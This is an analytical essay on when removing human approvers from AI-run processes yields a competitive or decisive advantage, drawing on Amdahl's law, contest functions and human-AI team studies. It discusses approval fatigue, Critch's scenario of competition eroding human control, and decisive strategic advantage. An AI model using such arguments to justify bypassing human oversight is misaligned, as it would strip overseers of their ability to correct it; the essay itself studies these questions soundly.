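# Where Taking Humans Out of the Loop Gives a Decisive Advantage, and Where It Does Not

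## What does it mean to remove humans from the loop, and what would count as a decisive advantage?

A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve a machine's proposed action before it happens. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence (AI) for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a person in the loop and those without. Legislators, software companies and generals have since used the phrase as shorthand for the responsible use of AI. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a 2024 White House framework that forbade American agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

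Human approval takes time, and the people who can give it are scarce and expensive compared with software. Suppose one company or state lets its AI decide alone while most others keep people making the decisions. It might overtake the rest, overtake them in only a few activities, or gain nothing. Much depends on what holds an activity up. In some activities, the work waits for a person to decide, or for one of too few people to become available. In others, it waits for cells to grow, data to come in, a licence or a customer's trust, and a faster decision mostly means a longer wait afterwards.

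### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three arrangements by what the person can still do. For example, a car on a motorway might come up behind a slow lorry. If the car proposes to overtake and waits for the driver to press a button, the driver is *in the loop*. If it pulls out by itself while the driver watches and can take the wheel, the driver is *on the loop*. If nobody is at the wheel, or if the car swerves too fast for any driver to override it, people are *out of the loop* because no one can intervene in time.

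Having somebody present is therefore not enough to keep a human on the loop. In a 2012 report on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The US Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is hard to classify. An operator presses a button to authorise firing, but has so little time to do it that some critics consider the operator already out of the loop.

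DiNapoli, an army lawyer, would rather drop the terms. One of his complaints is that whether a person counts as in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, since the driver steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is only keeping the distance, the same driver is on the loop. The objection is fair, but Scharre and Horowitz offer a workable remedy, which is to name the task before calling any machine autonomous.

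His other complaint is harder to answer. The terms set no standard for what the person does, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as a human in the loop. An everyday example is Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which used to ask its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, as the company acknowledges, but in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* its engineers also describe an "approval fatigue" in which people who have clicked through enough requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this gets worse with practice, because long use of automated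 systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. Similarly, Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, describes executives who still sign off on decisions that an AI system has in effect already framed and steered.

An organisation whose people approve everything unread would lose very little judgement by removing them, and would gain only the seconds they spent clicking. For judging what removal is worth, the more interesting comparison is with a rival whose people really do decide.

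### Actions, tasks and goals

People can be removed from a process at three levels. The lowest is the single action, such as a self-driving car overtaking without anyone's approval. The next is the whole task, where the car drives from one town to another and nobody approves anything on the way. The highest is the choice of goals, such as where to go and whether to go at all. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the passenger of a self-driving car normally still makes this choice. For a company, the three levels might be paying one invoice, running the accounts department, and deciding what business to be in.

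Much of the disagreement about the loop arises because people are talking about different levels. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary-general of NATO, is thinking of the actions that follow an order, so he regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The American judge James Baker is thinking of the decision to have an autonomous machine at all. He holds that a human is always in the loop somehow, because people wrote the code and chose to deploy it. DiNapoli cites both views.

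Removing humans also saves more time at some levels than at others. A passenger can name the destination in a few seconds, but having to approve every touch of the brake would make the journey impossible. Handing over the choice of goals often saves the least time, although it is the most drastic step an organisation can take.

People can also make their decisions in advance. A driver who sets the cruise control to a certain speed and distance authorises many small adjustments without reviewing each one. Armed forces do the same with weapons. Scharre and Horowitz found that by 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision, to protect bases and vehicles against attacks that leave no time for a human response. An *augmented team*, one whose people use AI heavily but keep the decisions, can therefore run its fastest steps without a person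 in them. Its people write the rules beforehand (for example, which payments can be made, up to what sum and to whom) and step in when a case falls outside them.

Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which Claude Code proceeds without asking at every step, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, those who use the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). They chose the mode themselves, so some may already have been busier programmers. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent run alone for longer, in the longest sessions for more than forty minutes, but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. These users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they still chose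 what to build.

Authorising actions in advance makes it harder to win by removing people altogether. Where people can write good rules beforehand, the augmented team acts just as fast as the actor without human deciders. The latter gains an advantage only when events fit no rule and there is no time to ask a person.

### Two actors with the same AI

To measure the advantage of taking humans out of the loop, we need to compare actors that use the same AI. Comparing an autonomous actor with a firm that has no AI would credit autonomy with gains that come from the software. We can hold the AI constant because, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, developers can choose how autonomous a system is separately from how capable they make it. In the paper's example, an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools gets the same research question about the American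 economy at each of five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. In the middle, the agent plans and consults the user, and at the top the user only observes. A very capable agent can be at the bottom of this scale if it must consult its user before each action.

The contest is between an augmented team and an *autonomy defector*, an actor that removes its human deciders while its rivals keep theirs. The defector may remove them only from single actions, or it may hand over tasks and even goals to machines.

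An actor's lead could come in three grades. A *niche advantage* stays within one activity. For example, a trading firm may win every contest for a mispriced share but be no better than before at anything else. A *broad advantage* extends across most of the activities that make an actor rich or powerful. A *decisive advantage* is a lead so large and lasting that rivals cannot stop the leader from getting what it wants.

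The last of these comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of the idea, identifies a near precedent in the first years of the Cold War, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons. Some American hawks urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. Bostrom had separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. Because of cases like this, the essay includes both in its working definition, under which an actor has the advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued developing.

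That is still a very high bar because of nuclear weapons. However far ahead a state is, it cannot get its way if a rival can ruin it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" on power from advantages that are merely sweeping, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems but none over rivals who are only slightly behind. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the leading state would also not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

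All these works are about what an actor gains from having better AI than its rivals. The autonomy defector starts with a smaller advantage, because its AI is the same as theirs. Its move is also unusually easy to copy, since rivals can take humans out of the loop by changing their own rules, without having to discover or steal an algorithm. The lead will last only if rivals refuse to do the same, or if the defector turns a short lead into a permanent one before they follow.

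### Why some expect autonomy to win, and why others doubt it

The essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects AI systems without a human in the loop to win nearly everywhere. He argues against the proposal to make AI safe by confining it to advice, which he calls "tool AI", and leaving every action to people. His economic objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: as the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest one takes up a growing share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more there is to gain from removing the person, until doing so can be worthwhile even with an AI that is worse in other respects. Branwen adds that the overseer may stop being useful.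 He dates this change to about 2007 in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program. After that, he says, the side whose human made fewer mistakes increasingly won.

His other objection is that an AI that acts will also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. A system that only answers questions does none of this. An agent can also imitate a tool by only talking, so it should never do worse, provided it has learned when action is unhelpful. This is a strong argument against a question-answering system, but a weaker one against an augmented team. Much of the agency on Branwen's list is internal to the software, such as selecting training examples or tuning the network's settings, and a team can allow all of that while still deciding what the AI does in the world. The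 team is at a disadvantage when the learning itself requires outside action, as in a long series of experiments that must each wait for a person's approval.

Branwen grants that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is about that pressure. Critch tells the story of a "production web", which begins when software companies sell a management assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that let it make decisions close more deals, and close them faster, while firms that do not automate heavily fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, and find waiting for human-run banks a waste of time. In one version, some countries relax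 their regulations to attract such firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or decline. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt, and the outcome is the same. He argues that it makes no difference who moves first, because competition keeps rewarding whoever is faster.

These are stories, and Critch assumes their crucial step, that firms with human managers fall behind. He also describes a world in which nearly everybody ends up automating. If he is right, autonomy spreads and people lose control, but the first firm to automate need not keep any lead. Even if it correctly foresaw the trend, it might benefit for only a year or two.

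In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2023) doubts that most activities are limited by a lack of thinking. He argues that chess is a misleading example because a chess program has all the rules and the full position, so more computing always helps. Running a company or fighting a war depends on knowledge that others hold and on trial and error. Edison tested 1,600 materials in search of a filament for the light bulb. Such trials are slow and require help from people, who will want to know what they are helping with. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but he rejects the claim that a single system would do so quickly enough to take over the world. He expects power to stay dispersed because knowledge is spread across organizations such as rocket companies and arms manufacturers, and he expects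 that arms manufacturers will not share what they know with an AI seeking to take over.

When Lee raised the problem of trial and error with Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer would choose designs that need less of it, just as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. That may hold for some inventions. Lee suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks, which now looks too cautious, but his point about trials and other people's help does not depend on that prediction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is far more enthusiastic about AI but lists similar limiting factors. Economists also describe a *weak link*, an essential task whose low output limits the total however well the other tasks go. If Lee's limits are the ones that matter, they constrain the augmented team and the defector equally, and the defector gives up its people's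 judgement and gains almost nothing.

Branwen takes his main example from trading and Lee takes his from invention, so each could be right about his own field. In *Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) offer a first way to sort activities, by four dimensions in which AI can beat a person even when it is no more accurate. The first is speed, as when AI sharpens video faster than any retoucher could. The second is scale, as when advertisers' programs decide thousands of times a second, for every user at once, whether to bid for space on a web page. The third is scope, since one model can write code, essays and verse, and no single person could match it in all of them. The fourth is sophistication, the capacity to weigh more factors than people can, which is how AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Schneier and Sanders see little reason to use AI where people are not held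 back by limits in any of these four dimensions.

Schneier and Sanders were comparing machines with people, and fewer of the advantages they list remain when both sides have the machine. An augmented team already has the scope and most of the sophistication, because a chemist can read AlphaFold2's prediction and then decide what to do with it. But the team loses much of the software's speed and scale if an approver must look at each item, so a defector should look for its lead there. Measuring the time saved may not be enough to find that lead. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell without a person approving each order, turned out to be a different kind of trading, they observe, with its own strategies and risks. Timing how long a broker took over an order would not have revealed much about it.

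## How much faster does a process become when the human step is removed?

Suppose a shop takes twenty hours to process a refund request. The request waits nineteen hours for a clerk, and the software and the bank need one hour for everything else. If an AI makes the clerk's decision instantly, the refund takes one hour, which is twenty times as fast. Now suppose a laboratory grows cells for nineteen days, and its scientists then take a day to decide what to grow next. If an AI makes that decision instantly, each round takes nineteen days instead of twenty, so the laboratory is only about 5% faster.

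Both results follow from Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to show how little extra processors speed up a program whose steps must run in order. The *cycle time* is the time for one full round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. Let h be the share of that time spent waiting for people to decide. Removing the wait leaves 1 − h of the original cycle time, so the cycle becomes 1/(1 − h) times as fast. For illustration, a human share of 95% gives a factor of 20, a share of 50% gives 2, and a share of 5% gives 1.05.

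The formula gives the maximum speedup, because the AI also needs time to decide. If it took an hour per refund, the total would be two hours and the process would be ten times faster. But a clerk who used the same AI to handle each request in an hour would also bring the total to two hours. Even a shop with an instant AI would be only twice as fast as that clerk. The relevant share is therefore the one measured in the augmented team's current process, with all its software and advance permissions in place.

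### The next slowest step

Without the clerk, the refund takes only the hour needed by the software and the bank. Halving that hour would have shortened the original process by 2.5%, but now it shortens the process by 50%. The clerk's decision is no longer the *binding constraint*, the step that currently limits the whole process, so making decisions even faster would not speed up the refund.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, calls this "bottleneck migration" and gives an invented example from chip design. A change to a chip takes 100 units of time: 20 for writing the new design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for verification. An AI that writes designs twenty times as fast cuts the total to 81, making the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and verification then takes up 86% of the time. Even if the AI wrote designs instantly, the job would be only 1.25 times as fast.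 Wang then supposes that the engineers can reuse three-quarters of their earlier checks, though this adds some bookkeeping, and the total falls from 81 to 32.5.

Removing people speeds up a process more once the other steps have become faster. Suppose, in the same example, that people do all the coordination and review. Taking out their 10 units makes the original job 1.11 times as fast, but taking out the same 10 units after both improvements makes it 1.44 times as fast. This is why Branwen expects better AI to keep raising the pressure to remove the overseer. The effect depends on the other steps speeding up. In the laboratory, the cells grow no faster than before, so the human share of the total time stays small.

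### When a small lead wins everything

Being twenty times as fast does not make anyone twenty times as rich. Economists describe the link between effort and reward with a *contest function*. If x and y are the speeds of two rivals, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

where the exponent r measures how much a lead counts. The usual inputs are money, soldiers or effort, but speed can take their place. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that one can also read the result as a share of the prize, which suits a market that two firms divide between them. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, interpret a low r as a noisy contest. As r approaches zero the result becomes a lottery, and as it approaches infinity the side with the greater effort wins for certain.

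The following chances of winning are illustrations, calculated from the formula.

| Speed compared with the rival | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 50% | 51% | 62% | 99% |
| 2 times | 52% | 67% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 20 times | 57% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A 5% lead in speed barely improves an actor's chance of winning when the exponent r is 1, but makes winning almost certain when r is 100. A contest in which being slightly faster wins most of the prize is a *race*. When r is 0.1, an actor twenty times as fast as its rival still loses 43% of the time. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

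A winner-take-all rule is not enough to make r high. A patent may go entirely to whoever files first, but if luck in the laboratory can shift the filing date by years, a team that works 5% faster will win only slightly more often than its rival. In a full race, the prize goes to the leader and chance has little effect on who leads.

Hirshleifer also proposed a version of the function that uses the difference between the two sides instead of the ratio. For speed, the choice can matter a good deal. Being 5% faster saves about 17 days on a year-long project and about 48 millionths of a second on a trade that takes a thousandth of a second. The ratio formula gives both leads the same value. But an exchange that fills the first order to arrive will reward the lead of 48 millionths of a second, while a client choosing between two builders may not care about the 17 days.

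Most activities have no published value of r. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers seldom observe effort directly, and that rival formulas fit the same results about equally well. Measurement is difficult even in sport, where the records are excellent. Jia's study of professional basketball excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players and the score no longer reflects what the teams can do.

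The size of the prize matters as much as the chance of winning it. With r at 100, a 5% lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to 99%, which is worth about $5 if the prize is $10. With r at 1, the same lead adds just over one percentage point, but this is worth about $12 million on a $1 billion contract. A competitor with that lead in the $10 race would have to run it about 2.5 million times to gain as much, which is possible in some markets.

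### What people supply besides delay

Amdahl's law treats the human step only as a delay. But the person may also be providing information about what they want, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this case. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions. The AI can guess what the user would choose in most of them, but a certain fraction are novel, and the user has to specify those. People also spend effort on splitting up the work, checking the output and correcting mistakes. Liang assumes that the effort spent on each of these jobs, including specifying the novel decisions, grows in proportion to the size of the task.

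A better AI reduces the effort per decision without changing this proportion. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel. When the AI is more accurate, catches most of its own errors, and is checked less, human effort per decision falls from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the effort of specifying a single decision.

Liang admits that the straight line follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. One is that decisions are independent. If a single instruction settles hundreds of them, people have far less to do. Another is that every decision is either novel or routine, when the AI might instead guess right 70% of the time. Liang argues that this makes the relationship less exact but keeps it proportional. The model also assumes that a person must inspect the output, but code with good tests and mathematics with machine-checked proofs don't require this. Finally, it assumes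 that users know what they want at the outset. Users who find out as they go are needed even more, while an AI with aims of its own would need no instructions and falls outside the model.

The remaining assumption is that the AI learns nothing during a task. If it did learn, it could ask fewer questions as the work went on, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. The boldest result is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stops growing, with nothing in between, and Liang also calls this the result most likely to be wrong.

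The novel fraction limits how much faster an augmented team can work. If a tenth of the work has to pass through people one decision at a time, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times as fast. An autonomy defector can exceed this limit by letting the AI guess what people want instead of asking them. The time saved is a real advantage if the guesses are good enough or if nobody had a preference. Where a machine can check the result, the augmented team can automate the checking too, and the defector's lead shrinks to the time people spend saying what they want.

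Coordination between people also slows work. In Liang's version for whole organisations, agents that multiply each person's output by ten shrink the ideal team from 100 people to about 18, because each member creates more work for the others to integrate. The job then takes 55 units of time instead of 100, which is far short of a tenfold speedup. The parameters are invented, but the result suggests that a defector could save the time its rivals spend in meetings as well as the time they spend making decisions, if its agents coordinate better than people do.

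### Agents wait for one another too

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how well agents share work. They used Amdahl's law in its original form, in which several workers divide whatever part of a job is divisible. Teams of one to five copies of the same language model wrote a mathematics library, analysed data and produced a drawing in code. Each job had twenty subtasks. In the most divisible version, eighteen were independent, so the law allows five agents a speed-up of at most 3.6 times. In the least divisible version, sixteen depended on one another, which lowers the limit to 1.2 times.

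The gains followed the predicted order, and the chained jobs hardly benefited from extra agents. Even on the most divisible jobs, teams generally fell short of the law's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. The median speed-up was 1.36 times when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, but 0.88 when the agents divided the work among themselves, so the typical self-organized team took longer than a single agent. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files, began subtasks before the earlier ones they relied on were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Their one advantage was that a quick agent could pick up work from a slow one.

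No person approved anything in either arrangement, so the agents were waiting only for each other. The plan fixed in advance did better, and an augmented team can write such a plan before the work starts. Still, the teams and jobs were small, and the researchers knew beforehand which subtasks depended on which. Agents working on a messier problem would have to discover that themselves.

To account for such losses, *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of agents in the formula by an efficiency between 0 and 1. If nine-tenths of a job is divisible, five agents at an efficiency of one half work 2.2 times as fast as one agent, compared with 3.6 times at full efficiency. Adding agents can also reduce the quality of the work. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with one to seven agents on computer-terminal tasks, performance peaked at an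 intermediate team size, while the cost kept rising roughly in step with the complexity of the system. Copies of a model also tend to repeat one another's answers and mistakes, so *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small pilot test to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, that number eventually stops rising as more agents are added.

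### Where the formula misleads

Steps in a process often overlap, but Amdahl's law adds up their times as if each step waited for the last. An engineer may review yesterday's design while the software works on today's, and removing the engineer then saves no time. Wang makes the same point about faster design tools, which do not shorten the process if their output was already waiting in a queue for review. The human share should therefore include only the hours when all other work is waiting for a person, regardless of how many hours people work.

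The law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people who get more computing power usually take on larger problems. If a team spends half its day on steps that only one agent can do and half on work that five agents share, it completes what would take one agent three days. If the job were fixed instead, and half of one agent's work could be shared, five agents would finish it only 1.67 times as fast as one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project of this kind at Anthropic. Sixteen agents, working without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Carlini chose the goal, but the project might never have started if someone had needed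 to approve every step. The limit on such work may be how many agents one person can oversee, which a measure of speed does not capture.

Removing a person can also change the remaining steps. If a manager approves stock orders once a month, the shop has to buy a month's goods at a time. Without that approval, the software could order every evening and the shop could manage with a much smaller storeroom. High-frequency trading changed in a similar way. A shop that keeps its manager in the loop can copy much of the new arrangement, though, by giving its software a monthly budget.

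Mistakes reduce the speed gained by removing people. Suppose people always get it right, the AI alone gets it right a fraction q of the time, and a failed round only loses the time needed to repeat it. If people account for a share h of the original cycle, the defector needs an average of 1/q rounds, each lasting 1 − h of that cycle, so it is faster only if q is greater than 1 − h. It can fail almost nineteen times in twenty when the human share is 95%, but fewer than one time in twenty when the share is 5%. Long tasks are harder to complete without an error. Liang calculates that a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, all succeed only 36.6% of the time. If one error meant starting again, removing people would save time only if they accounted for more than 63% of the cycle. Errors that do lasting damage raise the required success rate further.

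### Three questions to ask of any activity

How much faster a process becomes without the human step depends on the share of the cycle during which the whole process waits for a person. That share should be measured at a rival that already uses the same AI well. If it is small, removing people cannot make the process much faster, although it may still allow more work or a different way of working.

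The value of speed depends on what the runner-up gets and how often the slightly faster side finishes first. If the loser keeps most of its business, or luck decides most contests, even a large lead in speed brings little benefit.

How large is the prize? This includes how often the contest comes round, and whether winning one makes it easier to win the next.

Depending on the answers, a small speedup can be worth more than a large one. The shop gives refunds twenty times as fast, but if its customers choose where to buy by price, it gains few of them. The laboratory is only 5% faster, but saving one day in every twenty could win it a valuable patent if the patent goes to whoever files first, its rival started on the same day, and the cells grow predictably.

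## Do decisions get better or worse when the human is removed?

Removing a person from a process changes the quality of its decisions as well as their speed. A clerk who reviews software's refund decisions may catch its mistakes, or may overrule it when it is right. To find out which happens more often, researchers can give the same task to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people working with that AI.

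Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Most of the experiments tested only whether the AI helped, and on average it did. A smaller group of 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, which is necessary to test for *human-AI synergy*, in which a team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. On average, these experiments found no synergy, and the teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

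The researchers measured both effects with Hedges' g, which puts exam marks, error rates and completion times on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores within the groups), with a slight correction for small samples. Across all 1,955 effects, teams beat people working alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team outscores about 70% of unaided people. In the 171 effects that allow a comparison with the better of the human and the AI, teams did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). On the same assumption, that puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

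AI agents did nearly all the work of this review. They started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations from every paper they accepted until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full texts, and copied out the averages, spreads and sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent from a different family of models repeat some of the work, and it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and found no wrong figures in 30 papers. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and warn that different models may make similar errors.

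The larger difficulty is that the experiments disagree widely. About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Experiments that test the AI alone may also be unusual in other ways. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to g = −0.20.

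An autonomy defector gets only the AI's performance, even on tasks at which the human was better. An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found that, on average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Where the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Where the human was stronger, the team did better than the human alone (g = 0.46), so removing the human would have lowered performance by even more than that.

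In one experiment from the 2024 review, adding a person to the AI made decisions worse on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, an AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. As AI improves, there will probably be more tasks like the hotel reviews, where the AI does better alone.

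### Why a second opinion can make things worse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a second opinion never hurts an ideal reasoner who knows how reliable both sources are and how much their evidence overlaps, because such a reasoner can ignore it. Real people seldom know the overlap. They often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same facts, and so count those facts twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*.

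Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI work from separate evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1%. If both read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who assumes the flags are independent will believe it is 83.1%. Such overlap may be common in research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI can rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

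*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, works out when an AI alone beats a person who double-counts the clues they share with the AI. In the simplest version of the model, all clues are equally informative, and capability is proportional to the number of clues. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case. A human judge has ten clues about which of two people is telling the truth, and would be right 76% of the time alone. The judge has half of the AI's clues. An ideal judge hears the same two opinions but weighs them correctly.

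| Clues the AI has | Clues they share | AI alone | Judge who double-counts | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 16 | 8 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |

Double-counting does no harm when the AI has ten clues, because the judge should give both opinions equal weight anyway. When the AI has twenty clues, including all ten of the judge's, the judge should agree with it, and counting those ten again lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

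Let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. For a person who double-counts but otherwise trusts the AI fully, the AI alone does best once its capability exceeds the person's by a factor of

(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

The factor is about 5.9 when a tenth of the clues are shared, 1.62 when half are, and 1.07 when nine-tenths are, so a person who knows much the same things as the AI soon becomes a hindrance. Large overlaps also make weak AI harmful. With nine-tenths shared, an AI less than 0.8 times as capable as the person makes that person less accurate. An ideal reasoner would never reach either threshold, so training people to recognise shared evidence would keep them useful for longer.

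Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Help from the AI raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the difference between workers using it and the AI alone was not significant.

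Double-counting probably explains little of GPT-4o's lead, because the researchers estimate that the workers already had only about 7% of its evidence. Distrust mattered more, as the workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. Under the model, even with no shared evidence, people this sceptical working with the AI do worse than the AI alone once it is about 2.3 times as capable as they are.

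In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people departed more from an AI lie detector's verdicts when the verdicts were more confident, especially when they called a statement a lie. The 373 participants read written statements with verdicts from a fictitious AI that was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Departing from the verdicts either reduced accuracy or made no difference. Participants overrated their own skill at spotting lies, but Loconte and colleagues also mention the social cost of accusing someone. A person who hesitates to call someone a liar may be weighing the harm of a false accusation, which accuracy scores do not measure.

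### When the team wins

Some recent teams have beaten every AI they worked with. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players chose AI teammates for two tournaments. On the team questions, players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw answers from two AIs and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either AI gave it would have scored 77.6%, so software that only chose between the AIs' answers could not have matched the teams.

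The teams also found the solution in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AIs were right at first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if people and AI make the same mistakes often enough, no rule that weighs their answers by confidence can beat the better partner. This theoretical limit does not cover discussions that produce an answer nobody had before.

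The quiz suited the teams, however. Its questions were written to expose the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the AI teammates used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players might contribute less to a team with a stronger AI.

In another part of the game, the AIs answered by themselves unless the players muted them, which put the players on the loop. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored higher than if they had left the AIs on throughout, even though players usually muted them later than they should have.

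Law students working with an AI assistant did about as well as the assistant alone at checking whether debt collectors' requests for court judgments meet seven legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 66 law students an assistant that cites the relevant passages in each case file. The assisted students were more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements, by one to three percentage points, and less accurate on the seventh, by two points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern in the 2024 review would predict that adding students made the results worse, because the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. The citations may have helped, because students could check a quoted date faster than they could find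 it themselves.

Dividing the work may help too. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, relative to the better partner alone, where people and AI handled different subtasks. The evidence is thin because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments. But it suggests that an augmented team could respond to a defector by using people only for the decisions they improve. The defector would then gain at most speed, and would lose quality wherever people still help.

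A team that splits decisions between people and AI has to know which to give to each, and that can be hard. On one dataset in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the best AI was right 53.4% of the time. None of the tested methods for dividing items between people and the AI did better, although a perfect method would have reached 70.4%.
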